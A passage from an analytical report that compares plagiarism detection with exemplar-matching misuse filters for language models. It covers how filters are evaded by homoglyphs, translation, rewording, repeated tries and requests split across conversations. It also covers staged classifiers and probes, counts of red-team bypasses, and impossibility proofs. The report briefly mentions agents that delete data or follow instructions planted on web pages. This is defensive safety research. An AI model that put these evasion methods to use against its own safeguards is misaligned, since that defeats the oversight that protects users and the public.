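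An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the filter then misses more misuse. PAN's detectors don't need to be as strict. About 12% of what the 2014 winner reported was wrong, which is tolerable when a teacher reviews each report but much less so when software refuses requests automatically and nearly all of the traffic is harmless.

In Xiao's experiment, raising DonkeyRail's threshold eliminated most of its recall without keeping false alarms low. Xiao raised the threshold until DonkeyRail flagged none of 192 legitimate replies set aside for calibration. At that threshold, it caught only 1 of the 19 real cases instead of 11. It also flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies to new kinds of request, and 69 of 192 when a different model had written them.

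In semantic caches, too, an error rate measured on one set of queries may not hold on another. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that a cache with a fixed threshold of 0.97 matched 66% of queries in a set of chat prompts but 23% in a set of web searches. In the worst case, the cache returned wrong answers at ten times the permitted rate. They also set a threshold using the first tenth of a stream of queries, where it kept wrong answers within a limit of 1%. When the stream moved on to other classes of query, the error rate over the whole stream rose to between 11% and 13%.

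### How much coverage a store can provide

PAN's separate task of searching the web for sources is the nearest equivalent to coverage. If a detector found 59% of the sources, the best result in that task, and then recovered 88% of the text, as the 2014 winner did, it would recover about 52% overall. Potthast and colleagues calculate that all 14 search programs together would have found 85% of the sources, so many of the failures came from the search methods. Better search methods can't help a filter that holds no suitable exemplar.

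Work by Cheema and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often a large store holds a close match for an ordinary request. They split two large collections of chatbot conversations in half, stored one half of each, and looked up the queries from the other half. In one collection, LMSYS, 68% of the queries matched a stored query with a similarity above 0.8. In the other, WildChat, only 40% did, although the store held hundreds of thousands of queries.

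These figures are an imperfect guide to coverage of harmful requests. A similarity above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that two people want the same thing, and both collections contain many identical queries. The researchers had also removed from LMSYS the conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged. Harmful requests could be more repetitive than ordinary ones, since jailbreak templates circulate widely, but they could also be less repetitive. Still, the invented coverage of 0.5 is not absurdly low.

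In Chang and colleagues' experiment, their system added attacks that it first missed to its store of examples. It caught 3.3% of attack prompts when the store was empty and 80% after about 90 attack prompts. The matching method stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the stored examples.

Such a small number of examples was enough because many of the attacks reused a template. Detection of several template-based attacks approached 100% after a handful of additions, but it stayed much lower for two kinds of attack in which a language model had repeatedly revised each prompt. Ninety examples can cover a few popular templates without covering most of what people might ask for.

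### Repeated tries

A student usually hands in an essay once, but when a filter refuses a request, the person who sent it finds out immediately and can try another version. If the filter catches each version with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k versions gets through is 1 − r^k. If r is 0.82, that chance is 18% after one try, 45% after three and 86% after ten.

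The calculation assumes that every request is equally easy to disguise. Suppose instead that the filter always catches 80% of requests, however people word them, and has a 10% chance of catching each version of the other 20%. Average recall on a single try is still 82%, but after ten tries only 20% of the requests have got through, rather than 86%.

Repeated attempts by language models show the same effect. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, success improves much more slowly, because some problems have only a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

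*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives each model eight tries at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a model called Sol succeeded on every try at eight tasks and failed every try at five. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, we would expect fewer than one task with all successes and fewer than one with all failures.

People also learn from failure, which could make later tries more likely to succeed than the first. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) reports that people's performance improved over repeated attempts in all three fields, but their runs of failures were longer than chance would predict. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Granting Multiple Tries* (2014) reports that the chance of solving an online homework problem was roughly constant after the first one or two tries, as the formula assumes.

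The students also gave up at a steady rate of roughly 0.25 to 0.35 per try. If people had a 30% chance of giving up after each refusal, and the filter caught each version with probability 0.82, about 42% would eventually succeed, even with unlimited tries. A determined person would succeed more often. But retrying only matters when the filter has a suitable exemplar. With coverage of 0.5 and the same recall, 59% of all harmful requests would get through on the first try, most of them because they have no exemplar.

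### The estimate against measured results

In English, Alanova and colleagues' filter caught between 3.3% and 91.9% of harmful prompts, depending on the benchmark, at a false positive rate of about 1%. With the winner's weighted recall of 82%, the formula gives 3.3% if coverage is 0.04. But the formula can match any result up to 82% if coverage is chosen after the result is known, so it predicts very little until coverage is measured independently.

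The measurements suggest that how well the exemplars cover harmful requests matters more than obfuscation. Translation lowered the filter's recall by 4 to 13 points on Benchmark 2, whereas 71% of the harmful English prompts in Benchmark 4 were not close to any exemplar, even at the looser threshold of about 0.66. Some of those prompts may still have made the same request as an exemplar in different words.

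Benchmark 1 shows another problem with the estimate. Its recall was 98% at the looser threshold, which also flagged 80% of the harmless prompts, but only 26% at a false positive rate of about 1%. The r in the formula is therefore meaningful only at a threshold where the operator can tolerate the false positives, and PAN's figures come from detectors with no limit on false positives.

Absolute rates don't carry over even between plagiarism collections, as the gap between Linq's recall on PAN's 2012 and 2025 data showed. Most plagdet scores were above 0.8 in 2014 but below 0.6 in 2025. Greiner-Petter and colleagues could not tell whether the 2025 task was harder or its detectors were simpler.

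The order of difficulty may carry over better. In PAN's 2010 competition, light automatic rewriting was the easiest disguise to detect, machine translation was harder, and human rewriting was the hardest. Embedding filters seem to follow a similar order. API7's models caught every near paraphrase, Alanova and colleagues' filter lost some recall on translated requests, and API7's models caught far fewer requests with the same aim but quite different wording.

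Translation also seems to affect trained filters more than light rewording does. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards, which are models that check the behaviour of AI agents, on instructions with typos, style changes, human paraphrasing or translation. Rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 percentage points more than a control did. It changed the verdicts of two guards built for agents by 3.5 and 1.8 points, and translation changed them two to three times as much. Translation had a larger effect than rewording on every guard that was affected at all.

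Even the ranking of disguises by how hard they are to detect is not fixed. In PAN's 2011 competition, machine translation was easier to detect than light automatic rewriting. An operator could use the plagiarism results to choose which disguises to test first, but would have to measure recall on the filter itself, at its operating threshold. To measure coverage, the operator would have to check separately whether each harmful request in a sample has a counterpart in the store of known examples.

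## Countermeasures and what they cost

When a disguised request gets past a filter that matches against known examples, the operator can try undoing the disguise before comparing texts, storing more examples, or sending doubtful requests to a slower check. Plagiarism researchers have tried versions of all three, and AI companies have recently published figures for the slower checks.

### Normalising the text

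The easiest disguise to undo replaces letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" on screen, but software stores it under a different code. Every word in the earlier bridge sentence contains a vowel, so replacing all the vowels would leave no word that matches the original, even though the sentence would look the same to a reader. Converting the letters back restores an exact match.

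Two collections built for PAN in 2015 contain passages like this. Zarrabi, Rafiei and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Text Reuse Corpora for Text Alignment Task of plagiarism Detection*, left these passages out of their assessment because they considered the disguise simple to reverse. This is an opinion rather than a measured rate, since they assessed the collections without running any detectors. It seems right, provided the software knows which letters to convert. Converting every Cyrillic letter would garble genuine Russian, so an operator should probably repair only words that mix alphabets.

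Rewording requires other countermeasures, such as stemming words, mapping synonyms and sorting n-grams. The table compares the organisers' baseline with four PAN detectors from 2014 that tolerate changed text in different ways. The times are for all 5,185 pairs of documents.

| Detector | What it tolerates | Recall, random | Recall, cyclic translation | Precision, all | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
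| Baseline | Very little | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 31 minutes |
| Rodríguez Torrejón | Reordering and one skipped word, using sorted 3-grams | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 42 seconds |
| Gross | Up to four words between the two words of a pair | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 3 minutes |
| Abnar | Likely word substitutions, such as synonyms | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 87 minutes |
| Shrestha | Edits within a sentence | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 70 hours |

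Detectors that tolerated moved or inserted words lost little precision or speed. Gross's detector found far more disguised text than the baseline with the same precision, and Rodríguez Torrejón's took about eight milliseconds per pair. Abnar's detector, which tolerated synonyms, did much worse. On PAN's newer set of verbatim and scrambled passages, it had a recall of 0.85 but a precision of only 0.55, and it took 20 hours. These detectors also differ in how they join and discard matches, and Potthast and colleagues do not separate the effect of each step, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of tolerating each kind of change.

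The simple countermeasures also work better against text disguised by a program than text disguised by people. Zarrabi and colleagues examined 20 passages from each collection. Reordering made up 36% of the changes in the program-scrambled passages but none in the two collections of simulated plagiarism, where 65% to 70% of the changes were replacements. Sorting n-grams, which counters reordering, would therefore have undone little of the disguise in the simulated plagiarism.

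Normalising text removes differences in meaning along with differences in form. Sorting the words in each 3-gram makes "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" identical. A synonym list that replaces "close" with "shut" may also turn "close friends" into "shut friends". Translating requests before matching can also merge distinct terms.

Stemming and synonym lists would probably help little in a filter that compares embeddings, since most synonyms barely change an embedding. Sorting the words might make the embeddings less accurate. Repairing characters is more promising, because a model may split a word containing foreign letters into pieces that rarely appeared together in its training data.

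### Adding exemplars

An operator can also leave the request as it is and store more examples to match it against. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well defences adapt after an incident. They took six known strategies for getting harmful requests past a model's safeguards and gave each defence from one to 25 successful examples of each strategy. They then measured how often new attempts succeeded, including attempts with modified versions of the strategies.

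To get more use out of each example, the researchers had a language model write variants that used the same strategy to ask for something else, up to 1,000 per strategy. They call this proliferation.

One of the five defences they tested was a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of about 6,000 harmless prompts and 5,000 to 6,000 attacks, most of them generated. Using the full set of variants roughly halved the attack success rate compared with using none. However, modifying the attack strategies weakened this defence more than it weakened those built on a language model. The best defence was a guard model retrained on the same kind of data. With one example per strategy, it cut successful attacks by 99.6% when the strategy was unchanged and by 93.6% when it was modified.

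This is indirect evidence about exemplar matching, because the embedding classifier was also trained on harmless prompts, while a plain filter stores only examples of what to block. Generated variants are also not always harmful. One supposed attack was a request for instructions on making an emergency warning signal from household materials. If an operator stored it as an exemplar, the filter might refuse ordinary questions about alarms. All five defences refused more harmless requests after adapting, though the increases were modest.

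Systems built since then automate more of the process. Chang and colleagues' system collects attack examples from public datasets and summaries of attack strategies from research papers. They added this material in 30 equal batches, and after one or two batches the system detected about as many attacks as the existing defences they compared it with.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports that Sangfor retrains its classifier instead of adding exemplars. Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which language models use to write about 4,000 training texts. Another program checks the texts, and the company trains a new version of the classifier. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the work. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language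 with little written text, because the models that write its training data are weak in such languages.

Half of the generated texts are harmless. For a new category of harm, the harmless texts are all on the same subject as the harmful ones and differ only in what they ask for. For example, some harmless texts about gambling discourage it. Without such texts, the classifier could learn to block the whole subject. After retraining on requests that facilitate gambling, the classifier's recall rose from 43% to 99% and its false positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%.

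An exemplar-matching filter could copy this by also storing harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and blocking a request only if it is closer to a harmful example than to a harmless one. Adding only harmful examples tends to raise false alarms along with recall, as happened in the tests of codebook size. But the comparison would still rely on embeddings, which are often poor at separating requests that share most of their words.

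Sangfor also uses similarity to find threats that nobody has reported. Its system gives each conversation x a novelty score, based on the ten training texts t closest to it:

novelty(x) = the average of 1 − cos(f(x), f(t)) over those ten texts

A high score means the conversation resembles nothing in the training data. The system groups high-scoring conversations and shows staff only groups of at least 30. Staff then decide whether each group is a new kind of harm or just a new subject. An operator of an exemplar-matching filter could search for gaps in coverage in the same way, but the search would miss rare requests, and most unfamiliar conversations are presumably harmless.

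### Choosing a method by type of disguise

Loose matching finds more summaries but also reports more innocent text when no summary is present. Several PAN entrants in 2014 therefore tried to predict how someone had disguised a passage and chose their settings based on that prediction. Palkovskii and Belov's detector, for instance, sorted cases into unaltered, scrambled, summarised and undefined, and used separate settings for each.

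Their detector had a precision of 0.96 on verbatim copies, compared with 0.83 for the winner, but it recovered only 18% of the summarised text. They did not explain in detail how the prediction worked or report how often it was right, so its contribution is hard to judge.

In 2014, Kong and colleagues kept their detector's earlier method of matching sentences and added a classifier to predict whether a passage was disguised. Precision rose from 0.83 to 0.84 and recall fell from 0.813 to 0.807, so the classifier made almost no difference overall. Potthast and colleagues called the trend encouraging, but said nobody had yet analysed these attempts well enough to show that they helped.

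The winning team developed the idea further in a 2015 version of its detector. *Text Alignment System for Plagiarism Detection, version 2.0* (2015) provides that version along with a paper on recognising the type of disguise. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) describes an improved version of the winning detector that identifies the type of disguise before looking for matching sentences.

Later results also suggest that the best method depends on the disguise. *GNAT* (2023) describes a tool that aligns texts using sentence embeddings and reports that this method did much better than others on PAN's summaries. The advantage may be smaller than it looks if the scores have the flaw Belyy and colleagues found, which rewards a detector for marking the whole source article.

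A filter has less information for such a prediction than a PAN detector, which can compare the length of a passage with that of its supposed source, as the 2014 winner did. A filter can't make this comparison because the exemplar that a request disguises, if there is one, hasn't been identified. It can still detect the language, mixed alphabets or unusual length from the request alone, and then use a different threshold, repair the letters, or split the text into sentences.

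A misuse filter could also run several methods on every request and block anything that at least one of them matches. If two methods each refuse 1% of harmless requests, together they refuse between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they refuse the same ones.

### Matching as one of several stages

A false match does less damage if it leads only to a closer look. Alanova and colleagues propose their filter as a lightweight first line of defence, which a more careful check could follow. The two checks can be combined in two ways, which have very different drawbacks.

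The cheaper way is to send only the matches to the second check. If the first check costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and a share e of requests goes on to the second, then:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

The second check can't catch harmful prompts that the first one doesn't pass on. On Benchmark 4, matching at the threshold of about 0.66 would pass on only 28.8% of the harmful prompts, so even a perfect second check would catch no more than that. A lower threshold would pass on more harmful prompts, but also more harmless ones. Given the AUROC of 0.615 that Alanova and colleagues report on this benchmark, a threshold that passed on 90% of the harmful prompts would also pass on at least 32% of the harmless ones, and probably many more.

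The other way is to block close matches immediately and run the slower second check on everything else, as Yu and colleagues' system for AI agents does. This avoids the ceiling on recall but saves little money, because if 0.1% of requests are harmful, the second check must still process nearly all the traffic.

Chang and colleagues' system also works this way, using a language model to run its checks. Screening a request takes 6.8 seconds on average, and checking the answer takes another 3.6. A million queries cost about $6,000 if the system decides from the request alone and $9,000 if it also checks the answer. The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. ChatGPT wrote those prompts, so the rates on real traffic could differ.

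### What the large laboratories use

The largest AI companies have also described staged filters, but theirs use trained models. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, summarises the results. In a test on 10,000 synthetic attacks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic estimated that cost from the amount of text each classifier would read and write, at the prices it charges customers.

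*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors to this design, all of which judge the answer together with the request. The table compares them with a newer implementation of the original design. The third column counts serious bypasses, in which testers obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
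|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last row is a weighted sum of numbers the protected model already computes as it processes and generates text, so it needs almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. If the original design still increases compute by about 24%, the design with the probe increases it by around 1%.

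The refusal rates are far below the 1% at which Alanova and colleagues mostly compared their filters. At 0.05%, a service refuses 500 requests in a million, and some of those refusals are correct. But these classifiers look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a filter that covered more kinds of misuse would probably refuse more requests.

The counts of bypasses are too small to rank the three newer systems. At the second system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about two bypasses, which is close to the one that testers found. Together, the three newer systems had 8 bypasses in about 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that they improve on the older design. Testing conditions also varied, and experts outside the paid testing programme found ways to bypass the third system consistently, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

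Google DeepMind's design also starts with a probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version that consults a language model only when the probe's score falls within a set distance of its threshold. According to *Exstill*, the combination sent about 8% of traffic to the language model and was more accurate than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The developers warn that most of the differences between their methods fall within the margin of error.

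OpenAI's design is the closest to exemplar matching. Cunningham and colleagues report that its first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether a text concerns a high-risk subject such as biology. If it does, the text goes to a second check that uses more compute. Embeddings are good at recognising subjects, so a matching filter with a low threshold could serve as the first stage. It would need exemplars for every subject of concern, but it would not have to distinguish dangerous questions from innocent ones.

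A business that buys a gateway can combine matching with a separate classifier or judge. It usually can't add a probe, because a probe needs access to the protected model's internal numbers.

### Checking the answer

Checking the answer helps because a disguised request often becomes clearer once the model responds. For example, if someone scatters a request across a longer text, the model has to put the pieces together to answer it. But an answer in coded language may look innocent unless it is read with the request that set up the code, so Anthropic replaced its separate checks on requests and answers with one that reads both together.

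Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much a disguise can worsen the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered a set of difficult science questions with 74% accuracy. When the researchers disguised the questions and answers in two ways that testers had used to get past the older classifiers, accuracy fell to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

Matching answers against stored examples of harmful answers seems to add little to checking requests. Chang and colleagues selected attack prompts that had produced harmful answers. Their request check missed 13.7% of them, and the answer check caught only 15.9% of those misses, which raised overall detection by about two percentage points. The prompts that the request check missed may have been unusually hard to detect. A separate system, in which several language models examined answers together, caught 47.3% of all the selected prompts without checking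 requests.

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so checking answers for misuse also means either delaying the text or working on incomplete sentences. Anthropic's newer classifiers read the answer in small batches as the model produces it.

### Human review

In plagiarism detection, a match is usually a reason for someone to check the document. Potthast and colleagues describe a detector that, as its last step, cleans up the matches and displays them for a person to inspect. They also score detectors for users who only want to know whether a document deserves further investigation. A person can then see whether the writer credited the source, which a similarity score can't show.

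Human review is too slow for a filter that must decide at once, and it takes a lot of labor. If a service receives a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to reviewers, who spend a minute on each, the reviews take about 167 hours of work a day. A language-model judge can handle the doubtful cases instead, as in the staged systems, but it also makes mistakes.

Operators can still review samples afterwards. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* reports a manual check of 200 of its detector's results. If an operator checked 200 randomly chosen refusals and found 90% of them correct, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Checking requests that scored just below the threshold would help find exemplars missing from the store, but it would miss harmful requests that resemble nothing in it.

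Reviewing similar requests in groups takes less time than reviewing them one by one. Sangfor's staff review requests in groups, and the company requires their approval before retraining because someone could otherwise send misleading requests to train the system to misclassify. Any filter that adds examples automatically faces the same risk.

Delayed checks can also be automatic. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety model separately from the conversation so that users don't have to wait. This can reveal misuse in time to stop later requests, but it may not stop the first answer. Peng and colleagues say that responding after an incident works best when each failure does little harm or when misuse takes many exchanges. They warn that it may not be enough if a single answer could cause serious damage.

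## Harms that matching against examples cannot cover

The countermeasures above help when a filter has a suitable example but a disguise lowers the request's score below the threshold. Better scoring would not help with other harmful requests, because the comparison leaves out information an operator would need to recognise the harm.

| Harm | What the comparison leaves out | Counterpart in plagiarism |
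|---|---|---|
| A new kind of misuse | An exemplar | An essay written to order |
| Harm that depends on who is asking | The person's identity and purpose | A quotation with or without its reference |
| Harm spread over several requests | The other requests | A text assembled from many short borrowings |
| Harm in an answer or an agent's actions | Whatever follows the request | An essay title, before the essay exists |
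| Harm in a field where examples are dangerous | An exemplar that the operator can safely keep | A confidential source |

The harms that matching cannot cover have no sharp boundary. A filter can match a new kind of misuse once its operator stores an example of it. Even before then, some requests for it will score high because they resemble a stored example of something else.

### New harms and commissioned essays

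Students can pay a writing service for an essay that nobody has handed in before, so text-matching software has no source to find. *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson and Sutherland-Smith, 2018) describes an earlier study of 26 history essays bought from such services. Turnitin showed nothing unacceptable in 23 of them.

A filter is in the same position when a new kind of misuse first appears. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can stop every program with a given dangerous behaviour, because infinitely many programs behave that way. The proof applies less directly to matching against examples, because each example also blocks an unlimited number of texts close to it. Requests far from every example still get through, and a new kind of misuse may consist entirely of such requests.

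When a text has no known source, plagiarism researchers can use intrinsic detection, which searches only the suspicious document for breaks in style. PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) describes this as the only way to detect plagiarism when there are no texts to compare.

According to Potthast and colleagues, the 2011 detectors moved a window of 200 to 1,000 words through the document, 40 to 500 words at a time. At each position, the detectors counted features such as how often each run of three characters occurred, which reflects a writer's habits of spelling, punctuation and word choice. They then compared each window with the whole document, or with the other windows, and reported the windows that differed most.

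The method did badly at PAN. Potthast and colleagues report that only two of 18 teams made a serious attempt at it in 2010. The better detector found 16% of the plagiarism without a source, and about 15% of what it reported there was correct. The following year's best detector, by Oberreuter and colleagues, found 34%, and 31% of what it reported was correct. Another found 43%, but about 90% of what it reported was not plagiarized.

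Even the 0.34 is probably too high. Oberreuter's detector looked for words that were unusual in the rest of the document, and PAN's organisers had taken the planted passages from randomly chosen sources on other subjects. The detector may have been picking up changes of subject more than changes of style.

Teams did much better on a newer version of the task. Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025*, combined sentences from different people's Reddit posts and asked teams to find where the author changed. The best F1 score was 0.959 on documents that covered several topics and 0.830 on documents with one topic and similar styles. A program that never reported a change scored 0.453 on the single-topic documents. The teams could train on 4,200 documents of each type, built the same way as the test documents, so these scores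 may not hold for real essays.

An essay that one ghostwriter wrote from start to finish has no break in style to find. People can sometimes recognise one anyway. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith gave 15 experienced markers 20 assignments each, six of them bought, and asked which were bought. The markers caught 58% and wrongly suspected 17% of the genuine work. After a three-hour workshop, they caught 82% of a new set and wrongly suspected 13%. All the markers attended the workshop, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and practice may account for part of the gain.

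After the workshop, 73% of the markers' suspicions were correct, but that figure depends on how common bought essays are. If 5% of the assignments had been bought instead of 30%, only about a quarter of the suspicions would have been correct. In two earlier studies, markers who did not know to look for bought essays did not notice them.

Style analysis is of little use to a misuse filter because people paste all sorts of text into a chatbot, and a change of author doesn't indicate harm. The markers' approach of judging each text on its own merits carries over better. The best defense against new harms is to have a language model judge requests against a written policy and to regularly search for groups of unfamiliar requests. A trained classifier is a weaker substitute because, as Fomin found, it tends to miss kinds of harm absent from its training data. Even with a language model, the policy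 must anticipate the harm at least in general terms.

### The same words from different people

Text matching cannot distinguish quotation from plagiarism, because a copied sentence matches its source equally well with or without quotation marks and a reference. Campus Technology's *What to Do About Contract Cheating* (2018) cites a warning from Turnitin's own guide that correctly referenced quotations can produce matches. The article also describes university staff who took a 75% match to mean a paper was 75% plagiarised. Sutherland-Smith told the outlet that the software only provides evidence of matching text, and that a person has to decide what it means.

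A marker can see whether a student has cited a source, but the fact that decides whether a chatbot request is harmful may appear nowhere in the conversation. "How does this virus pass from one person to another?" could come from a nursing student, a worried parent or someone who wants to spread it. Administrators routinely ask "How can I tell whether a server has this flaw?", but the answer would also help an intruder. Identical requests have identical embeddings, so a filter that compares embeddings has to treat them alike. A trained classifier or a language-model judge that sees only the request has the same problem.

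Whatever the operator decides, the decision will be wrong for some of these people. Suppose that a share p of those who send a request would misuse the answer. Let H be the harm that the operator prevents by refusing one of them, and B the benefit of answering one of the others. Refusing everyone is worthwhile only if:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If one person in 1,000 would misuse the answer, refusing everyone is justified only if it prevents harm more than 999 times as large as the benefit to each legitimate user. Refusing to give facts found in any textbook prevents almost no harm. For a few questions about dangerous pathogens, the harm prevented could be large enough to justify refusing everyone.

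To do better than one rule for everyone, an operator needs information about each user. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that preventing misuse is a computer security problem, and suggest borrowing that field's access controls, which give trusted users more freedom than unknown ones. For example, a service could answer detailed questions about pathogens only for staff of laboratories it has checked. This is probably the best approach available, but it shuts out legitimate researchers without an institution, and it fails if someone steals an account. Asking people to state their purpose is much weaker, since anyone can make up a good reason.

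### Harm spread over several requests

Some writers assemble a text from phrases and single sentences borrowed from dozens of sources. Detectors tend to discard such short matches, but a detector that kept them could at least add them up, because they are all in one document.

A filter that screens each message separately can't recognize a harmful request that has been split into harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone can obtain the harmless parts of something harmful in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. In the earlier dinghy example, which stands in for a harmful plan, a person could ask which timber bends without cracking, how long varnish takes to dry and so on, without ever asking for the plan.

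In the simple model of summaries, where every point has its own direction in embedding space, if the exemplar makes eight points and a request makes one of them, their similarity is 1/√8, or 0.35. All eight requests together would score 1. But if the same conversation also made 24 unrelated points, its similarity would be 8/√(8 × 32), or 0.5, which is still below a threshold of 0.66. Embedding the whole conversation is therefore a poor solution, and a language model that reads the conversation and considers its parts together should do better.

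Checking a whole conversation still misses parts requested in separate conversations, which an operator can connect only by looking at the whole account. Glukhov and colleagues mention monitoring users as another standard security measure. Monitoring adds evidence, though often less than one might expect. Suppose one person in 100,000 has a certain harmful aim, and each of five questions is three times as common among such people as among everyone else. If the questions are independent, someone who asks all five is about 243 (3⁵) times as likely as the average person to have that aim, but the chance is still only about one in 400.

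Account histories are therefore better for deciding whom to examine more closely than for refusing requests automatically. Monitoring also means storing and reading people's conversations, and it misses anyone who uses several accounts or services.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that someone who splits a request must already know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, and that the answers may then add little to what that person knows. They think the risk needs to be assessed case by case. It is presumably greatest where the parts are hard to obtain but easy to combine.

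### Harm in the answer or in an agent's actions

Screening a request cannot detect harm that will appear only in the answer, just as checking an essay's title cannot detect plagiarism in the essay. For example, "Continue this story" could lead to almost any answer. Most production systems check answers as well as requests, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026).

With an AI agent, the harm may come many steps after the request. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete the only copy of the family photographs. An agent might also follow instructions on a web page as if they came from its user. In both cases, the original request doesn't resemble any example that an operator would store.

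Operators can still enforce some rules about actions perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes a monitor that watches a running program and stops it just before it takes any action on a fixed list. The monitor catches every listed action and never stops a program that takes none. By contrast, no algorithm can read programs before they run and correctly predict, for every one, whether it will take a listed action.

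An operator could therefore block the command that deletes a backup, however the user worded the request that led to it. This also matches against a list, and it works because a computer can recognise a command by its exact form.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor can see and stop every action and someone has listed the harmful actions beforehand. Amer and colleagues add that some programs take only ordinary actions, such as writing a file, but do harm through what they write. Sending an email is the same action whether the email is an invitation or a fraud, so the monitor would have to judge the text and would face the usual difficulties of doing so.

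The best approach is probably to set fixed limits on actions that are dangerous in themselves, and to have a person or another model check actions whose harm depends on their content. Amer and colleagues warn that an approval step alone is not responsible oversight. The people in charge also need enough information, time and authority to challenge what the system does.

### Fields where operators cannot keep examples

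A plagiarism detector cannot search a confidential report unless the owner allows it. Potthast and colleagues defend intrinsic detection partly because sources can become inaccessible. Misuse filters have a similar problem in the most dangerous fields, because a realistic collection of harmful requests would also show readers what to ask. The operator would have to restrict access to the collection, so companies could not freely pool their examples.

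Rzepka and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with their chatbot for questions about Japan's export controls. Real inquiries can involve highly sensitive matters, such as the distribution of dangerous materials, and privacy and security concerns usually prevent developers from training on them. The researchers instead used questions written by an expert who routinely answers academics' inquiries.

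Sharing embeddings instead of texts would give only partial protection, because anyone with the list and the embedding model could embed a guess and see how close it came to an entry. Gillam and Notley's short codes would reveal less, but detectors that used them missed nearly all reworded text.

Rzepka and colleagues' solution of storing permitted questions avoids the problem for a chatbot with a narrow purpose. For a general assistant, an operator could store harmless questions about each sensitive subject, which reveal nothing sensitive themselves, and send every similar request to a more careful check. Most of the matches would be innocent, so this could work only as a first stage.

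### What the impossibility results prove

Several papers go further and prove that no filter can be perfect. How much this matters in practice depends on their assumptions.

Glukhov and colleagues consider filters that judge content by its meaning. They show that, for texts that describe computer programs, no algorithm can classify every program correctly if a policy permits some behaviours and forbids others. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about idealised computers with unlimited memory. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, but point out that recognising malicious programs is hard in practice too.

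Another of their results covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can follow instructions to convert an answer into a form the recipient can reverse, that the filter doesn't know which forms the recipient can reverse, and that the converted answer counts as forbidden whenever the original would. Under these assumptions, any answer might be a converted version of a forbidden one, so a filter that must never let a forbidden answer through has to block everything.

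The conclusion is about certainty, which a useful filter doesn't need. A cake recipe could be a coded message, but a filter that lets cake recipes through will almost never be wrong to do so.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter with much less computing time than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter's developers can send the model prompts but cannot see inside it, and that innocent prompts are highly varied. It also assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, cryptographic problems that nobody can solve without spending a set amount of computing time.

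The assumption about computing time is realistic. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) explains that filters have to decide quickly and cannot follow long chains of reasoning, while the model can. A filter that matches requests against known examples is an extreme case of this limitation.

But the theorem shows only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, citing the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The theorem also doesn't apply to probes, which read the protected model's internal numbers.

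They prove a similar result for filters that check answers, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. The result applies only where harm is hard to recognise from the answer; otherwise, they note, the filter is trivial to build.

Amer and colleagues show that such proofs imply little about average error. If no algorithm can apply a policy perfectly and the model can produce any text, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts, but a filter's errors can still be as rare as one likes. For example, some finite set of texts makes up more than 99.9% of what the model produces. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in that set blocks every forbidden text, and the chance that it blocks a permitted one is less than 0.1%. However, someone has to sort the texts in the set first, and no single algorithm can do that for every set.

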